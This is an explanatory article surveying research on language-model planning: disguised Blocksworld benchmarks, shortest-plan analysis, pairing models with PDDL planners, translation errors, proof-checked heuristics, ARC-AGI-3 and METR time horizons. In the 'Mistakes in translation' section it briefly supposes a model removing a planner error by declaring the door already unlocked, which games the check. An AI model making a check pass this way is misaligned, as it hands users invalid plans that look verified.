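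The disguise also made Gemini 3.1 Pro reason for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. The amount of reasoning may help to explain why studies disagree. GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2 per cent of PlanBench's tiny disguised problems, yet the older GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 disguised Blocksworld problems that were mostly far larger. How researchers set up the models could easily matter more here than which model they tested.

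### Valid plans and shortest plans

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This strategy works for any Blocksworld problem, and it requires the model to keep track of where the blocks are but not to compare alternatives. It wastes actions whenever part of the goal is already in place. Corrêa and colleagues did not require shortest plans, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when these are needed.

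*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often Gemini 3 Pro finds a shortest plan. In its Blocksworld problems, a robot has to dig target blocks out of tall towers and stack them in a given order.

| Type of problem | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target block, increasingly tall towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
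| One target block per tower, more and more towers | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| At most one target block per tower, everything growing together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Two target blocks in every tower | 50 | 18 | 5 |

When no two targets share a tower, a simple procedure gives a shortest plan: remove whatever is on top of each target, then stack the targets. If two targets do share a tower, the robot can save actions by moving the upper one straight to the new stack instead of putting it on the table first. Finding this shortcut requires taking into account how one part of the goal affects another, as with the robot that could leave the key in C while collecting the parcel. Gemini usually did not find these shortcuts, and its plans for such problems were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary.

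Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model tracks the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision. This fairly describes most of the plans it completed for separate towers, but not the last row. Their main text also gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for that row, whereas the detailed results list 18 valid plans out of 50 (36 per cent). They report that Gemini did better than LAMA on large problems, but they gave LAMA only one minute per problem.

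Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, however long that plan was. If it had been trying many alternatives, its reasoning would probably have grown much faster than the plan. The steady rate suggests that it was working through a procedure one step at a time, which is also how Bohnet and colleagues interpret it.

Smaller models also seem better at reasoning about individual actions than about the structure of a whole problem. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. Neither size nor reasoning helped much with identifying which facts the agent can ever reach or which are landmarks, meaning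 facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. Keeping files of explored states and dead ends brought no further gain in overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use them. The study doesn't show whether the largest commercial models have the same weakness.

### Letting a planner do the search

Most people who want a plan have a description of the problem in ordinary language, but a planner needs it in a formal language such as PDDL. A language model can translate the description into PDDL, and the planner can then search for a plan. This combines the model's ability to interpret loose wording with the planner's ability to track the state reliably.

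La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system of this kind. The model first turns the description into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into PDDL. If a validator or the planner reports a problem, the model revises the files, up to four times. Finally, it translates the plan into ordinary language. The table compares the system with the same models working alone on four sets of PlanBench problems.

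| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which could already solve nearly every problem. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the plans, and scores changed by up to 12 percentage points when it graded the same results three times. A validator would have been more reliable, but grading errors of that size are far too small to explain GPT-5.4's gains.

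The planner helped much less with tasks such as finding a time when several people can meet. La Malfa and colleagues point out that these tasks mainly involve satisfying constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions. In Sokoban, using the planner sometimes made results worse. On puzzles with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 per cent alone and only 20 per cent with the planner, while GPT-5 rose from 34 to 40 per cent. Asking a model to write a formal description of a problem it can already solve gives it another chance to make a mistake.

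### Mistakes in translation

Jiang and colleagues studied such mistakes in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it the action models and asked it to write the file specifying the objects, initial state and goal. The planner's software could read 76 per cent of the files, but the planner found a plan for only 10 per cent of those. A typical file described a truck and a parcel correctly but left out the road between two places, so the truck could never leave.

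After further training on correct translations, 86 per cent of the files were readable, and 80 per cent of the readable files had a plan. Up to five rounds of feedback from the planner raised that share only to 81 per cent. The training made another model, GPT-OSS-20B, worse, and the feedback only offset the loss. The improved small model and a planner together solved 87.3 per cent of the disguised PlanBench problems, more than any of the much larger models solved alone.

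A planner's error messages reveal only mistakes that stop it from finding a plan. If the language model omits the rule that unlocking the door requires the key, the planner returns a faulty plan and no error. Repairs can introduce the same kind of mistake. If the planner finds no plan because the key is missing, the model could remove the error by writing in the file that the door is already unlocked.

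The model can also mistranslate the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models from 2025 90 requests, most of them from people who had never used PDDL. People had already written the action models. Half of the requests could not be expressed with the facts in the domain, and the language models were supposed to reject them. The language models handled between 92 and 96 per cent of the requests correctly. Their most common error was to write a goal for a request that they should have rejected. If a customer asked for room C to be warm, for instance, such a model might write a goal that lamp 7 be on, and the planner would then find a valid plan for that goal instead.

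### Writing a better heuristic

Language models can also help with the search itself, without choosing any actions. In Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for a whole domain, along with a proof that the estimate is never too high. A program called Lean checks the proof. If it is correct, A\* search with this heuristic returns only shortest plans. For the lift in Miconic, the heuristic is

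h(s) = 2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + other floors to visit

The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, who has to get in and out, one for each passenger aboard, who has to get out, and one move for each floor other than the current one where someone is waiting or wants to go. No action can lower this total by more than one, and the total is zero once everyone has arrived, so it can't exceed the number of actions still needed. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger for floor 5, and another passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 5. The heuristic gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which is exactly the number of actions needed.

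With five minutes per problem, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 problems from ten competition domains. Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. Much of the difference came from the Spanner domain, but without it LeanPlan still led by 209 to 191. Pereira and colleagues also created three new domains that GPT-5.6 Sol could not have seen in public data. In these domains, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 problems and Scorpion solved 51. These results are better evidence against mere recall than tests with random names, although they concern writing heuristics rather than plans.

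Developing a heuristic took about 70 minutes and cost $17 per domain on average, and solving further problems in the domain did not require the language model. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the problems, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches, and it rejected three of the 1,170 test problems.

A model can also write a program that produces plans for a whole domain. In *GenePlan* (2026), GPT-4o and a smaller version repeatedly improved such programs. The programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, compared with 0.93 for Fast Downward, on a scale where 1 means matching the best known plan every time. But hiding the names severely reduced the models' ability to write working programs.

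### When nobody explains the rules

In all of these tests, someone tells the model what actions do and what the goal is. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, the agent has to discover both and then achieve the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes how the benchmark puts an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions. People can solve essentially all of the games.

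In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with a special one. The standard set-up discards the model's reasoning after every move so that companies' models can be compared on equal terms. The special one lets Astra keep its reasoning. With the special set-up, Astra took on average about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

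The model was the same both times, so the gap of 37 percentage points shows the effect of memory. An agent that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct what it has learned about the rules before every move, and it can't simply continue with a plan it has already made. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on exploration, learning and memory as well as planning, and a low score does not show which of them was lacking. The high score shows that a current model can combine all four, at least in games like these. ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike much of the real world.

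### Working for hours

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studies longer tasks, mostly in programming. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take much less than 12 hours to finish a task of that length.

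*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours, because too few of METR's tasks were beyond the model's ability. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, which is the upper edge of METR's range according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). Models have clearly improved a great deal, but METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure by how much.

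Time horizons also depend on knowledge of programming, skill with tools and the ability to notice mistakes. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error messages and try something else, so it can often complete a long task through a series of short plans. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, by contrast, a single impossible action invalidates a thousand-step plan. An agent's time horizon could therefore lengthen because it recovers better from mistakes, even if it is no better at planning ahead.

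METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals can change along the way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that, in real research, models can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. That data comes from the companies' own work, so it is more realistic but harder for outsiders to check.

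The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more open-ended task, in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training over 20 times faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while METR estimates that people spend around $2,500 for each 1 per cent gained. Contributors to the volunteer project said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work.
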